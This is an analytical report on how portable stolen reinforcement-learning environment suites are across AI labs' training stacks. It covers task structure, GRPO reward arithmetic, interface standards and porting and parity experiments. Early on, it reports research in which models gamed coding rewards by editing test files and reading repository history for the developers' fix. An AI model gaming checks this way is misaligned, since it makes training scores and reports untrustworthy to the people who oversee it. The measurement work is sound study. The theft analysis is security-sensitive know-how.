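# How portable stolen reinforcement learning environments are across training stacks

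## What an environment suite contains and what portability means

Companies that make large language models train them first on huge amounts of text and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each task also needs a setting, such as a computer with broken software on it for a model learning to repair software. An environment suite is a collection of tasks together with the isolated computers, tools and scoring programs they need. AI labs build suites themselves or buy them from vendors, some of which sell the same suite to several customers.

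A suite consists largely of files, so a thief could copy it. It is less obvious what a rival lab could do with the copy, because the suite's engineers wrote the files for one particular training stack, meaning the machines and software that run the model and the tasks and update the model.

### One task from start to finish

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes the full record of a task that serves as a good example. The task is a bug report about DeepChem, an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user made a dataset of ten rows, deleted the first row, wrote the shortened data back and checked the dataset's size. The library returned ten instead of nine.

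The record contains the text of this report and an identifier for the exact version of the code that had the bug (a "commit" in git). It also contains the one line DeepChem's developers added to fix the bug, and a short test script that repeats the user's steps and checks for nine.

During training, the model gets the bug report and a container, which is a sealed-off package of operating system, installed libraries and files that runs in much the same way on any suitable machine. This container holds DeepChem at the recorded commit. The model cannot access the fix or the test. It acts by writing messages, and a program called the harness finds the command in each one, runs it in the container and returns the output before the model writes its next message. Golubev and colleagues allowed ordinary shell commands plus a few special ones for opening, searching and editing files. A sensible attempt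 would reproduce the bug, find the function that reports the size, edit the code, rerun the script and then issue the command "submit", which ends the attempt.

The grader, the program that does the scoring, adds the hidden test only at this point and runs it. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. The record has a field for older tests that must keep passing, but it is empty for this task. The reward therefore depends entirely on one script, and a patch that corrected the size but broke some other function would apparently still score 1.

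Keeping the test hidden matters a good deal. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models took shortcuts in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, before the team blocked them. Models edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. They read the repository's history, which can contain the developers' own fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%.

### Eight attempts and one update

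A single score is of little use, since a pass may only mean that the task was easy. The usual remedy is to let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the results. Each complete attempt is a rollout. Du and colleagues ran eight per task and Golubev and colleagues ten. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the comparison method now in common use, sampled 64 answers per question. The method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and it turns each reward $R_i$ into an "advantage" by measuring it against the rest of the group:

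$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the DeepChem bug pass. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, with $k$ passes among $G$ attempts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026) centre their analysis on this formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. In this example, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{12}/8$, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

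The trainer, the software that changes the model's weights, then applies each attempt's number to every token (word or piece of a word) the model wrote in that attempt. Tokens in the two passing attempts become more likely and tokens in the six failing ones become less likely, though each failing attempt counts a third as much as a passing one. The method is crude, because a pointless directory listing in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the bug.

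If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. For a model that solves the task with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ attempts is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is about 10% for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time and about 85% for one that succeeds 2% of the time. The pass rate depends on the model as much as on the task, so a suite well suited to one lab's model may be mostly useless for training another's.

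### What the files contain

The field's vocabulary is unsettled. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at labs and environment companies for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that some people use "environment" for one container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. But the parts that make up an environment are fairly constant.

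| Part of the suite | In a bug-fix task | What it relies on elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The bug report and the instructions for acting | A harness that understands the same command format |
| Task files | The code at a fixed commit, the reference fix, time and memory limits | Storage that the sandboxes can reach |
| Container images or build recipes | The installed system, or the script that installs it | For an image, the right type of processor; for a recipe, outside servers that still offer the same packages |
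| Tools | Shell, file editor, search, "submit" | The harness, which passes commands to them |
| Graders | Hidden tests, the script that runs them, sometimes a scoring guide | Testing software and, for a scoring guide, a judge model |
| Harness | The program between model and container | A connection to the system that generates the model's text |

Du and colleagues show how these parts are stored on disk for a second bug-fix task, from a Python library called sepal_ui. The task is a directory with a build recipe, the hidden test, a script to run it, a program to read the results, and a manifest that sets limits of one processor, 4,096 megabytes of memory, and 3,000 seconds for the attempt. The build recipe starts from a ready-made container image that is not in the directory, and the manifest identifies that image only by name. Each row in the trainer's list of tasks is just a pointer to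 a directory on shared storage. A thief who took only the list would have almost nothing, and one who took only the directories would still need the images or some way to rebuild them.

Some protections also sit outside the task directory. In LEGO-RL, a firewall that the model cannot alter stops it from downloading the fix, and the sandbox system hides the repository's history until grading starts. A rival who ran the same tasks and tests without these protections could well get many false passes.

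### What stays behind

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a large training stack in full. A sampler generates the model's text on one set of chips while a trainer updates the weights on another. A sandbox service starts the containers, preserves their files and keeps their processes running between commands. A judge service runs a separate model that reads attempts after they have passed their tests, and it can cancel the reward if it finds cheating. A control service coordinates the other parts. A copied suite includes none of these parts, though a rival that already does reinforcement learning will have its own version of most of them.

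The division between suite and stack is less clean than the list suggests, because parts of the stack affect the reward. Without Reflection's judge, for example, some attempts that scored 0 at Reflection would score 1 elsewhere. The judge's written criteria could be among the stolen files, but the judge model is a running service with its own weights. Another example is the penalty for long attempts in the training set-up of Golubev and colleagues. They raised the turn limit from 40 to 80 between their first and second stages of training, which increased the reward for a correct patch that took 25 turns from 0.5 to about 0.79, independently of the tests. The advantage formula is a further example. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by $\sigma$, so the eight DeepChem scores yield advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

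Training can also change when the environment suite stays the same. Partway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded their sampler, and the new version turned on filters that discard unlikely tokens. Evaluation scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten iterations. The team attributes the drop to a mismatch between the trainer, whose calculations assumed the model's full range of outputs, and the sampler, which now drew from a truncated range. Performance recovered once they removed the filters.

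The harness could count as part of either the environment or the training stack. Du and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, and they connected three existing coding harnesses to one trainer through small code adapters that translate between interfaces. Interfaces differ from lab to lab, so a thief who took a harness would probably need an adapter too.

### Four tests of portability

An environment can be "portable" in at least four senses: it runs on the rival's machines, it scores the same attempts the same way as it did originally, training on it improves the rival's model, and it does all this at training scale.

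An environment runs on a new stack if the container starts, the tools respond and the grader returns a meaningful number. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a check that looks only at whether the test command exited normally can approve an environment in which the intended tests never ran. The report therefore accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and their outcomes repeat from run to run. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of software tasks in less common programming languages, repeats the installation, build and tests from scratch in a clean container. Both teams were checking environments on their own systems. A rival would have to repeat the checks on different systems, perhaps months later, when an outside package that a build recipe calls for may have changed or vanished, a problem engineers call dependency drift.

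One way to test scoring would be to give the original and the copy identical attempts and compare the rewards. Labs already run similar checks for their own quality control. For its terminal tasks, *Beam Model Technical Report* requires that the reference solution score 1.0 in five runs out of five and that a script that does nothing score 0.0 in all five. Golubev and colleagues ran tests 50 times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results, which came mostly from calls to outside services and from floating-point rounding. Checks with a perfect answer and an empty one are useful but limited, since a model's attempts mostly fall somewhere in between. Reflection's team similarly notes that reference solutions do not always follow the routes a model would find. A parity experiment is a broader test that runs the same model and harness on the original environment and on the port, then compares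 the scores.

Small scoring errors can do real damage. If the copied grader wrongly fails one of the two correct patches among the eight DeepChem attempts, perhaps because a library version differs, the only patch that still passes gets +2.65. The other correct patch drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so the trainer pushes the model away from a correct solution. However, a rival does not need the victim's exact scores. A grader that is somewhat stricter or looser than the original could still train a model perfectly well if it is right about which attempts solve the task.

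Improvement means better performance on tasks the model did not train on, and it depends partly on how well the suite fits the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* defines difficulty as difficulty "for training a particular model". Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, partly by observing how its own model handled them. A thief would benefit from that filtering without doing the work, but the difficulty of the tasks would be suited to Reflection's model. Training can also fail even when the tasks run. Du and colleagues describe a run on 449 tasks in which the average training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps. The model had stopped using its tools and was writing shell commands as ordinary text. Failed container set-ups did not explain the collapse. A fault in how the system recorded the model's tokens may have contributed, but the evidence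 was inconclusive.

The rival must also run the environments at scale, which depends mostly on its own training stack. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The median rollout in its main reinforcement learning run took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took over an hour. A rough calculation from those figures puts tens of thousands of rollouts in progress at any moment. Running at scale also depends somewhat on whether the stolen files include finished images or only build recipes. Du and colleagues found that a sandbox took a median of 1.04 seconds to set up from a finished image and 36.2 seconds when the system had to build the image from a recipe first. Anyone with working recipes could build each image once and store it, so the delay looks more like a nuisance than a barrier.

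Environment suites can be compared with pretraining code, the software a lab uses to first train a model on text, by applying the same four tests. On new infrastructure, pretraining code has to run, reproduce the same error figures during training, produce a good model and keep thousands of chips busy. An environment suite is plausibly easier to move because its interface with the stack is narrow. Commands go into a container, text comes back, and a score follows at the end. Pretraining code is itself part of the stack and deals directly with the chips and the network between them. This argument is strongest for running and scoring, and much weaker for improvement and scale, where the suite depends on a sampler, a trainer and a fleet of sandboxes that the rival must already have.

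No public case shows a rival training a model on a stolen suite. The available evidence is indirect and comes from engineers' ports of public environments to new frameworks, labs' descriptions of their own systems, interviews with buyers and sellers, and companies' breach disclosures. The ports of public environments probably make the job look easier than it would be for a thief, because an engineer who gets a strange score from a public environment can ask the people who built it.

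## Interface standards: what they fix and what they leave to each lab

The interface between an environment and a training stack is narrow enough to standardize. If two labs followed the same standard, an environment from one should run at the other without an adapter. Several public standards now exist for language-model environments, and most borrow from Gym, a library OpenAI released in 2016 for simpler kinds of reinforcement learning.

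### The Gym interface

A typical Gym environment is a small game or physics simulation, such as one where the program must balance a pole on a moving cart. A training program needs only two functions to use it. `reset()` starts a new episode and returns the first observation. `step(action)` carries out one action and originally returned four values: the new observation, the reward, a true-or-false flag called `done`, and a dictionary of extra information. The program keeps calling `step()` until `done` is true. This loop is the same for every game, so a researcher can swap one environment for another by changing a name.

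The `done` flag turned out to be a mistake because it doesn't show whether an episode ended because the pole fell over or because time ran out while the pole was still up. Many training methods estimate how much reward will follow from each position, and they should use that estimate after a timeout but zero after a fall. Suppose the last step earned no reward, the estimate of what follows is 10 and the method discounts the future by 0.99 per step. The correct training target after a timeout is 9.9, but a program that treats every `done` as a real ending uses 0. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for tutorials on one such method and found that only one got this right (*Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*).

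Gym 0.26 replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` for real endings and `truncated` for timeouts. `step()` now returned five values instead of four, which crashed every program that unpacked four. The maintainers broke the old code on purpose. They had considered a special `done` value that also stored the reason for the ending, but rejected it because old programs would have kept running and computing the wrong target.

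Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* covers the other changes in that release, such as those to random seeds and to what `reset()` returns, and offers wrappers that let new programs use old environments. These wrappers are adapters in the sense used here, and most of what they do is trivial. But a wrapper can only pass on what the environment recorded, so if an old environment didn't record that time had run out, no wrapper can fill in the `truncated` flag correctly. By the time of *Gymnasium* (2024), users had raised more than 500 issues on the project. With Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0*, the maintainers said they intended to make no more breaking changes for the foreseeable future.

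### Five designs for language models

A model that repairs software needs tools with names and arguments, a container of files, and a grader that may run for minutes after the model finishes. Gym's interface never had to cover these, and five public designs add them in different ways.

**OpenEnv** stays closest to Gym. Meta and Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, launched it in October 2025 with *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025). Each environment is a small web server in a container, and the trainer calls `reset()`, `step()` and `state()` over the network. Environments can also offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

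**Verifiers** comes from Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models and runs a hub for environments. Its *verifiers v1*, announced in July 2026, splits an environment into a taskset (the data, tools and scoring), a harness and a runtime (where the work happens). Any harness can in principle work with any taskset, because Verifiers puts a server between the harness and the sampler. The harness sends requests as it would to a commercial model, in any of three common formats, and the server translates them, passes them on and records everything.

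In NVIDIA's NeMo Gym library, an environment consists of a dataset, a harness, a verifier (NVIDIA's word for the grader) and the state of the current attempt. One server runs the model, another runs the harness, and a third runs the task's resources and grader.

**The Open Reward Standard** comes from General Reasoning, a start-up whose OpenReward platform listed more than 330 environments at its 2026 public beta, according to AI Engineer's *General Reasoning*. The standard defines a few web requests for listing tasks, getting a prompt, listing tools and calling a tool. Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* says it works with any programming language and any host, whether OpenReward's platform, a lab's own servers or a laptop.

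**Harbor** started as a tool for running agent benchmarks, and its standard is a folder layout with no server. Harbor's *Overview* lists an instruction file, a settings file, a directory that defines the container, and separate directories for the reference solution and the tests. The test script must write the reward, a number, to a fixed location in the container.

| Design | Where the environment runs | How tools are declared | When the reward is computed | Who drives the conversation |
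|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv | Server in a container | As actions for `step()`, or through MCP | With each step, or after the attempt | Trainer, or the agent's own harness |
| Verifiers v1 | Local process, local container or remote sandbox | In the taskset; a harness can bring its own | After the attempt, from the full record | Harness |
| NeMo Gym | Separate servers for model, harness and resources | On the resources server or in the harness | After the attempt | Harness |
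| Open Reward Standard | Web server, hosted anywhere | As functions marked as tools, which the server lists on request | With any tool result | Trainer or other client |
| Harbor | Container defined in the task folder | By the harness | After the attempt, by a test script | Harness |

In the simplest arrangement, the trainer runs the exchange of messages and tool calls. A commercial coding agent has its own loop, tools and stopping rules, so a lab can't train it this way without rebuilding it. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, therefore offers a second, experimental mode, in which the agent runs until it stops by itself and a small proxy records each exchange with the model for the trainer to use afterwards. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* demonstrates this mode with a coding agent called opencode, and OpenEnv's *Coding Agent Training with TRL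 (Pi)* does the same for another agent.

Recording an agent from the outside requires some knowledge of how it works. Opencode, for example, makes extra calls to the model to title the conversation and summarise earlier messages. These calls appear in the same record as the real work, so whoever sets up the training has to write a filter that removes them. Otherwise, the reward for a correct bug fix would also reinforce the title.

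### One task in two formats

The differences are easier to see in a trivial task. Here is an addition problem in the style of Verifiers:

```
task:
    prompt = "What is 17 + 17?"
    answer = "34"

reward(rollout):
    if rollout.last_reply == answer: return 1
    else: return 0
```

And here it is in the style of the Open Reward Standard, whose tools return a result together with an optional reward and a flag for the end of the episode, as the documentation of the OpenReward Python package describes:

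```
task:
    prompt = "What is 17 + 17? Submit your answer."
    answer = 34

tool submit(number):
    reward = 1 if number == answer else 0
    return text "Received.", reward, finished = true
```

Both versions have the same question and answer but reward different behavior. A model that replies "34" scores 1 in the first version and gets no reward in the second, because it never called the tool. A model that replies "The answer is 34." fails the first version, which requires an exact text match. The second version allows any amount of prose around the number, provided the model calls `submit`.

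An adapter between the two is short. It can offer `submit` as a tool, store the reward that comes back and return it when the rollout ends. Hugging Face's guide to TRL has such a wrapper for a toy environment that echoes the model's messages. The wrapper is a class of about fifteen lines with two functions. One resets the stored reward. The other, which TRL presents to the model as a tool, sends the model's message to the environment and stores the new reward.

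The guide's wrapper for the word game Wordle is only slightly longer, but its author had to know more. The game server returns the whole history of the game after every guess, so the wrapper cuts out the part the model has already seen. It also sets the reward to zero after an invalid move. In this mode, TRL keeps going until the model stops calling tools or runs out of tokens, regardless of the server's `done` flag, so the wrapper answers any guess made after the game ends with the error message "Game over." None of this follows from the definition of `step()`, so someone with a stolen copy would have to work it out, which they could do by reading a few transcripts.

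Reward timing can cause scoring errors without crashing the adapter. An environment with three milestones might return 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 as the model reaches them. An adapter that adds up the rewards gives a complete attempt 1.0. One that keeps only the latest reward, as the toy wrapper does, gives it 0.5, the same as an attempt that skipped the first two milestones.

### Why a shared interface saves work

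The usual argument for standards is that they reduce the number of adapters engineers must write. If there are $m$ kinds of environment and $n$ trainers, and each pair needs its own adapter, engineers must write $m \times n$ adapters. With a shared interface, each environment and each trainer needs only one, which makes $m + n$. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* lists five environment libraries that work with NeMo Gym (Aviary, Harbor, OpenEnv, Reasoning Gym and Verifiers) and three training frameworks. Connecting each library directly to each framework would take 15 adapters, while connecting them through NeMo Gym takes 8. For 20 kinds of environment and 10 trainers, the totals are 200 and 30, and adding an eleventh trainer would require 20 more adapters without the shared interface but only one with it.

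This argument is about a whole community of builders and users, and it doesn't carry over well to a thief. A rival with one trainer and one stolen suite has $m = n = 1$, so it needs at most one adapter. A standard saves the rival that adapter only if the suite already follows the standard and the trainer already supports it. The number of different interfaces inside the suite matters much more to the rival.

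The sum also assumes one shared interface, and there are at least five. For five designs to each read the other four directly would take 20 importers, some of which exist. Verifiers fully supports Harbor tasks and has early "alpha" support for NeMo Gym and OpenEnv. In June 2026, OpenEnv contributor burtenshaw proposed an import command (*add external environment import rfc*) that would detect the Open Reward Standard or Verifiers in an environment's source code and generate the wrapper automatically.

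Among these projects, Harbor's format has spread furthest. Verifiers, NeMo Gym and TRL can all use it, as can Tinker, the training service of Thinking Machines. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* shows that Inspect, an evaluation framework, can use it too. The format has probably spread because it is easy to support. A Harbor task is a folder, and a program that can build a container, run a script and read a number from a file can use it. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* treats the harness and the sandbox provider as free choices, so a lab can train on one suite with different sets of tools. This design is the worst for a victim of theft, because a copied folder contains the instruction, the container definition, the solution and the grader together.

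### OpenEnv and the question of rewards

On June 8, 2026, OpenEnv moved from its founders to a committee. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) names nine members: Meta's PyTorch team, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Prime Intellect, NVIDIA, Mercor, Fleet AI and Hugging Face. By August, OpenEnv also listed Microsoft and RadixArk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in neither list.

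The June announcement also narrowed the project's purpose. Hugging Face called OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". The standard covers how to package, run and connect to environments, but leaves it to other software to define rewards and design training loops.

OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, part of the manual for version 0.4.1, presents a toolkit for building graders from small reusable pieces and calls it OpenEnv's "first-class abstraction for computing rewards". The toolkit goes back to a proposal by Darktex (2025), six months before the June announcement. The manual can be reconciled with the announcement because OpenEnv's *Core API* makes the rubric an optional part of an environment. A builder can put the grader inside the environment or score attempts with another library. A copy of an OpenEnv-compliant environment may therefore lack the grader, in which case it can run but won't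 produce a useful score on its own.

Even a grader that comes with the environment may be incomplete. In Darktex's proposal, the grader calls judge models and databases as external services. The trainer can also change the weights of the reward's components during a run, for example to phase out a reward for good formatting, and the schedule for those changes would be part of the training code.

Further proposals were open in June. In *add Environment dataset (taskset) RFC*, burtenshaw suggested attaching environments to datasets on Hugging Face's site, which would give OpenEnv a standard way to store lists of tasks. The announcement promised another proposal on external rewards. OpenEnv seems to be moving towards standardising everything around the reward but not the reward itself.

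Hugging Face's guide to TRL separates an environment's verdict, which should be reusable, from the reward used in training, which depends on what the trainer wants from the model. In the opencode example, the environment reports the fraction of hidden tests that passed. The training code turns this into pass or fail and subtracts small penalties for unwanted behavior, such as never running the code. In experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, Hugging Face's engineers found that pass-or-fail rewards gave a cleaner training signal than partial credit.

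The choice can reverse what the model learns from an attempt. Say four attempts at a task pass 10, 9, 5 and 0 of its ten tests. With the GRPO formula from the previous section, the two scoring rules give these advantages:

| Tests passed | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | +1.02 | +1.73 |
| 9 of 10 | +0.76 | −0.58 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
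| 0 of 10 | −1.52 | −0.58 |

Under one rule, the model learns to imitate the attempt that passed nine tests, and under the other it learns to avoid that attempt, even though the environment, including its tests, is identical. A thief who took the environment without the victim's training code would have to choose a rule, but any lab with reinforcement learning experience has made this choice many times.

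GRPO doesn't estimate future rewards, so the mistake that Gym's maintainers were trying to prevent can't occur, but a trainer still needs a rule for attempts that end early because a container crashes or times out. TRL accepts an empty reward, which removes the attempt from its group. In the DeepChem example, suppose that two of the six failures were crashed containers. If the trainer counts them as zeros, the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58. If it drops them, the advantages become +1.41 and −0.71. The difference is small here, but it would be larger on a rival's sandboxes if they crashed more often. Counting crashes as zeros would also push the model away from whatever it was doing when the container crashed.

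Some rewards can't be computed from a single attempt. Prime Intellect's documentation for an earlier version of Verifiers describes graders that score a group of attempts together, for instance to rank them or to reward variety. NeMo Gym's catalogue includes an environment in which a judge model compares several answers to the same prompt. A server that returns one number for one attempt can't support these rewards, so the scoring has to move into the trainer or wait until all the attempts are in.

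### Whether a stolen suite would plug in

A stolen suite would work without changes only if it followed a public standard, the rival's trainer supported the same version of that standard, and the standard covered everything that affects the score.

Some developers use public formats for their own training. NVIDIA released more than 70 NeMo Gym environments alongside its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, including those used to train it (NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.3). Prime Intellect reports moving all its internal environments to the new Verifiers format. LEGO-RL's task directories closely resemble Harbor's. These examples don't show what the labs with the most valuable suites do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not obliged to follow any public standard, and Hugging Face argues for OpenEnv on the grounds that the leading labs train each model to fit one particular harness "like hand in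 glove".

A private format offers less protection than it seems to, however. Reflection trained on nearly a million tasks, which is too many to integrate one by one. A lab that trains at this scale must have a uniform way to start a task, pass commands to it and collect a score. An outsider who works out that convention can write one adapter for the whole suite, whatever its size. The adapter doesn't have to work for every task. If 2% of 100,000 tasks break the convention, the outsider can drop those 2,000 and keep the other 98,000.

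The stolen files may not share a format, though, because a lab that buys environments from ten vendors might receive ten formats and translate them in its own training code. A thief who copied the vendors' files but not the translation code would have ten small porting jobs, and the vendors might have the documentation for each. The interviews and market reports discussed later may show to what extent buyers require vendors to deliver in one format.

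Web-based designs add a more basic obstacle, since the environment's files may not be at the lab. With OpenEnv, the machine that runs the trainer installs a small client containing the server's address and message format. An environment under the Open Reward Standard can run entirely on its maker's platform. Someone who broke into a customer of such a vendor would find an address and perhaps an access key, which the vendor could cancel. The design that makes an environment easiest to use from anywhere can therefore also make it harder to steal, provided the vendor hosts it. If the lab runs the server itself, an intruder can copy the container like any other file.

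Two parties can follow the same standard and still have incompatible tools. Harbor lets a builder define a task's container in several formats, including one for groups of containers and another for supercomputers, as long as whoever uses the task supports the format. Thinking Machines' reader for Tinker requires the most common format, a `Dockerfile`. It would need extra code to load a valid Harbor task that defines its container another way. It apparently would also need extra code to load Harbor's multi-step tasks, which keep a separate instruction for each step. An engineer could close these gaps in an afternoon.

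OpenEnv servers accept one session at a time by default, but a trainer may open 64 at once, and Hugging Face warns that training will fail until someone changes the setting. Changing it is safe only if each session has its own working directory and shares no data with the others. If the environment's builder didn't plan for that, two attempts could overwrite each other's files and get meaningless scores. The rival could instead run 64 copies of the container, which would use more memory.

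Environments can also stop working or behave differently when the library version changes. Prime Intellect has frozen the old Verifiers code and plans to remove it, after which older environments will run only with an older copy of the library. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym versions 0.6 and 0.7 describe changes that affect older configurations and commands. Version 0.7 introduced a new server that coordinates the harness, the resources and the grading. Older configurations still run through an automatically generated compatibility layer, but they produce a warning. In version 0.6, a command-line option that names a harness began to apply to every task, instead of only to tasks that hadn't specified one. This change was harder to notice, because an old command that used the option would still run but could send some tasks to a different harness than their builder intended. Gym's maintainers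 deliberately broke existing code to avoid this kind of silent change. A thief can avoid the problem by using the same version as the victim, if the stolen files record it.

OpenEnv and NeMo Gym both warn users to expect bugs and changing interfaces. OpenEnv's launch announcement in October 2025 mentioned work with four training libraries, TRL, TorchForge, verl and SkyRL, but in June 2026 OpenEnv's *RL Framework Integration* had instructions only for TRL and listed TorchForge and SkyRL as planned. NovaSky, the Berkeley group behind SkyRL, has connected its trainer to Harbor. In one post, it advertises the range of tasks that this single integration makes available, but also warns that a working set-up depends on many parts at once and that "the subtle interactions between them are where things break".

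The fact that two systems follow the same specification does not show that they give the same scores. A more direct check would be to regrade stored attempts, or rollouts, with known scores on the new system. NeMo Gym has had a command for this since version 0.5, and version 0.7 extended it to some rollouts recorded by other systems. A rival that had stolen old rollouts together with the environments could test its copy of the graders this way without running a model. For public environments, the closest equivalent is records from engineers who rebuilt them in new frameworks and compared the scores.

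## Porting exercises: the same environments rebuilt in new frameworks

Engineers regularly port public environments between frameworks, and three projects from 2026 documented the work well. Getting a port to run was fairly quick in all three, often because a coding agent wrote most of it. Two of the projects also tested whether the ports behave like the originals, which took more effort. The main tests needed a working original for comparison.

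### One word game in six frameworks

In May 2026, developers comparing frameworks built the same environment in six of them: OpenEnv, the Open Reward Standard, NeMo Gym, Verifiers, SkyRL Gym (from NovaSky) and GEM, which stays close to Gymnasium. They concluded that the environment ports across all six and that the choice between frameworks is mostly a matter of convenience.

They also gave the job to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which produced complete versions of the word game Wordle for all six frameworks in a single session. The versions for Verifiers, SkyRL Gym and GEM took minutes. These frameworks run the environment inside the training program, so the whole game fits in one Python file. The other three run it as a web server, and Claude needed extra attempts to get the container definitions and deployment settings right, though the game itself wasn't a problem.

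The developers listed a snag for each framework:

| Framework | Snag |
|---|---|
| OpenEnv | The tool protocol is still changing, so adapters may need updates |
| Open Reward Standard | The client library mishandles server addresses, so the developers sent raw web requests instead |
| NeMo Gym | It needs Python 3.12, and its grading server rejects attempts recorded in an unexpected shape |
| Verifiers | The environment can't start without a dataset |
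| SkyRL Gym | `step()` returns a plain dictionary where a programmer would expect a structured object |
| GEM | The package may be missing, so the code has to check before importing it |

Each of these looks like a few hours' work at most, but Wordle is a very easy test. Its rules fit in a paragraph, it needs no container of installed software, and anyone who has played it can tell whether a version is right. A lab's bug-fix task has none of these advantages. The conclusion also covers only whether the six versions run, not whether the same guesses earn exactly the same reward in each.

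### More than 80 benchmarks in one format

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe a much larger project that did compare scores. Contributors ported more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor's folder format, including collections of bug fixes, spreadsheet jobs, legal questions and security holes. Benchmarks are built to measure models, but their tasks have the same parts as training tasks, and a trainer that reads Harbor folders can use them.

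Each benchmark needs one adapter, a program that reads the original data and writes a Harbor folder for every task. The number of tasks hardly matters, since a single adapter covers the Python part of SWE-smith, a collection of about 60,000 bug-fix tasks. This supports the earlier point that a rival could write one adapter for a whole suite if its format is uniform.

Some adapters are thin. The SWE-bench Multilingual adapter, for example, uses the container images and official grading program from the original benchmark, which has 300 bug-fix tasks in nine programming languages. Other benchmarks needed repairs first. SpreadsheetBench relied on Windows-only software, so its contributors switched to LibreOffice and made 11 corrections to the grader. DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, also needed 11 corrections before its own correct answers got full marks. The SWE-bench Pro grader silently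 rejected correct patches that didn't end with a newline.

Contributors found many of these faults by running the reference solutions. Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)* lists nine steps for a port, and writing the adapter is the second. The contributor must then show that every reference solution earns full reward. If one fails, the contributor runs it on the original benchmark to see whether the port or the solution is at fault. Sometimes it is the solution. In SWE-bench Pro, 15 of the 731 official patches are invalid and another 9 time out. In GSO, a benchmark about making code faster, 13 of 102 reference solutions fail because measured running times vary too much.

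The next step is the parity experiment, normally with three runs on each side. Both sides must use the same agent, model, tools, prompt and settings. Many of the original benchmarks had no agent, only a prompt for a model to answer, so the contributor copied the benchmark's code and added an agent that Harbor also supports. Seven of the benchmarks with completed parity experiments had their own custom agent, which the contributor also had to port.

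Every adapter also goes through three rounds of review. A bot checks the format, the documentation and the reference run. One to three trained reviewers then check the adaptation and the parity results, and the team lead gives final approval. Reviewers and contributors left more than 10,000 comments across the project, or over 100 per benchmark. The paper credits about 80 adapter contributors, roughly one per benchmark, in addition to the core team.

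Shi and colleagues list 60 benchmarks with completed parity experiments, 59 with scores for both sides. The two scores are within one point of each other for 42 benchmarks and within two points for 56. The table shows the three largest gaps and some other results that need a closer look. The number after each "±" is the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the contributor repeated the experiment.

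| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks compared | Original (%) | Port (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS | Difficult programming problems | 10 of 172 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 |
| PIXIU | Financial text | 435 of 54,083 | 90.1 ± 3.3 | 85.2 ± 6.4 |
| USACO | Programming olympiads | 304 of 304 | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 499 of 500 | 56.3 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.7 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | 463 of 463 | 48.4 ± 1.0 | 47.6 ± 0.4 |
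| GAIA2 | Simulated apps | 100 of 800 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 0.0 |
| MMAU | Understanding audio | 1,000 of 1,000 | 56.6 ± 0.8 | 56.6 ± 0.8 |
| SWE-smith | Bug fixes | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A port passes if the two averages agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. FrontierCS passes in spite of its 15.5-point gap because the scores are so noisy. If $s_o$ and $s_p$ are the standard errors for the original and the port, the standard error of the gap is

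$$\sqrt{s_o^2 + s_p^2} = \sqrt{11.5^2 + 9.9^2} \approx 15.2$$

The gap is therefore about one standard error, which could easily be chance. But a rough 95% range for the true gap runs from the port being 14 points easier to it being 45 points harder, so the experiment is little help in judging whether the port is correct.

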